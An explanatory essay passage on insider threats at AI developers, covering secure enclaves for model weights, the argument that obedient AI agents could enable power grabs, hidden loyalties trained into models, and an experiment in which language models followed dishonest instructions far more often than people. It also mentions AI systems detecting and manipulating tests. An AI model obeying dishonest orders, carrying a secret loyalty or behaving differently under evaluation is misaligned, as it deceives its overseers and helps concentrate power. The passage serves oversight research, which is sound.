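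The first arrangement is the most convenient, but it gives the cloud company the power that the enclave is supposed to remove. One administrator at the model's owner may also be able to gain that power by editing the rules. The last arrangement is the hardest to build. For models at its top two security levels, RAND's 2024 report calls for a key that the enclave creates and keeps.

Even then, everyone has to trust the cloud company's guarantee that the hardware measures the software correctly and that nobody has stolen the key that signs attestations. If the cloud company buys its processors, it depends on the chip maker for this guarantee, and also on the maker of the AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculation. RAND's report also requires enclaves at those two levels to resist physical attacks, but Intel and AMD don't promise that theirs do.

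The design protects the weights only while the model is answering requests. During training, the developer may hold them unencrypted in its own storage, where one careless backup, like the hospital's tape, would defeat the protection. Developers could in principle train inside enclaves too and never see their own weights. Anthropic says that in February 2026 it listed a study of using enclaves throughout its research as one of several possible long-term projects, but chose two others in April.

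### When AI does the work of people who might refuse

All these counts rest on the assumption that a large abuse needs many people. An executive who wants to spy on users or secretly retrain a model normally needs engineers to do it, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. They are mainly concerned with someone seizing control of a country. Past plotters needed soldiers and officials to obey them, but a leader needs far fewer willing people if AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials.

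They describe three ways this could happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an organisation. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that armies or governments later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. An AI company is an obvious place for the second and third, because its staff train the systems and use them first.

Suppose that an abuse needs 20 employees, and that each has a 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI agents that always obey replace 17 of them, the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%, even if the approval rules for the remaining three stay the same.

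Staff cuts on that scale may come soon. Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could do the work of large teams of top researchers, or at least greatly speed it up.

AI agents may not always obey, because developers can train them to refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse requests that would help someone seize power. But a person who controls the training can also remove the refusals. An Anthropic project has built a prototype that might make this harder to do in secret. It checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so it could reveal that someone had swapped in an altered model, but not that someone had trained a loyalty into the approved weights.

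### Experiments on giving dishonest orders

Köbis and colleagues tested both halves of this argument in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). They asked whether people give more dishonest orders to machines, and whether machines carry them out more readily than people do.

In the first experiments, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who had a machine report for them, about three-quarters were honest when they had to write explicit rules for it, such as what to report after rolling a three. Fewer than one in five were honest when they only had to set the machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A manager who wants a clerk to falsify an invoice usually has to ask the clerk to do it, but someone who moves a setting towards "profit"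 never has to put the lie into words.

Later experiments used the dice game and a game about reporting income for tax. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model to carry out. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked people, but the models were more likely to comply when the instructions called for complete dishonesty. People followed such instructions in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though they could earn money by complying, while models followed them in roughly 60% to 95%, depending on the model and the task. Adding a warning to the models' instructions reduced cheating, especially if it explicitly forbade cheating in that task, but usually didn't eliminate it.

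If a dishonest plan needed three people in a row to comply, and each did so 40% of the time, it would succeed about 6% of the time. With three machines that each complied 95% of the time, it would succeed about 86% of the time, or more often if the machines were copies that tended to make the same decisions.

The stakes were small, as in the other dice games, so the figures for people may not carry over to a request to steal a model. A machine doesn't face prison, so higher stakes might widen the gap between people and machines, unless the machine's developer has trained it to be more careful when the harm is greater. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more, though the agents in the Hugging Face incident rarely refused.

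### When fewer people need access

Automation can also make theft harder. Every researcher who can copy the weights could steal them. If software can run the experiments and return only the results, researchers no longer need that access. Automation can protect users' data in the same way, because a company that uses AI to look for abuse in conversations needs fewer employees to read them.

The two arguments concern different roles, though the same person often holds both. Automation makes a system safer when it takes away an employee's power to act alone, and more dangerous when it removes someone whose agreement is required. An engineer who can copy the weights and also reviews her colleagues' requests is both a risk and a safeguard, and replacing her with an AI agent removes both. The company could instead take away her access to the weights and keep her as a reviewer.

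An AI agent that takes over a researcher's work needs its own access, and anyone who can give it orders or change its instructions effectively has that access too. If 100 researchers lose the power to copy the weights but one administrator can tell an agent to copy them, one person is still enough to steal them. The company has fewer possible thieves, but also fewer colleagues who might notice something wrong.

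Automation will therefore probably make theft by an ordinary employee harder and abuse by someone at the top easier. To check whether this is happening at a particular company, an investigator could count the minimal groups able to cause each forbidden outcome before and after a team automates its work. Both counts would have to include everyone who can instruct or retrain the agents. Comparing the two counts would show whether the company had mainly removed people who could act alone or people whose consent it needed.

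The investigator would also have to compare how often people and AI agents refuse improper orders. With the board's permission, an executive could send staff and agents the same improper but harmless orders, and the investigator could record who complied, refused or reported them. Employees might hear about the test and behave better for a while. AI agents might also behave better during the test, since Anthropic warns that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests.

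Outsiders would need unusual access to run such a study. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company with deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by mid-December 2026 on how governments could support this elsewhere. Evaluators could measure both effects if they could see the permission tables and send the test orders themselves, and if the executives under test could not choose which results the evaluators published.
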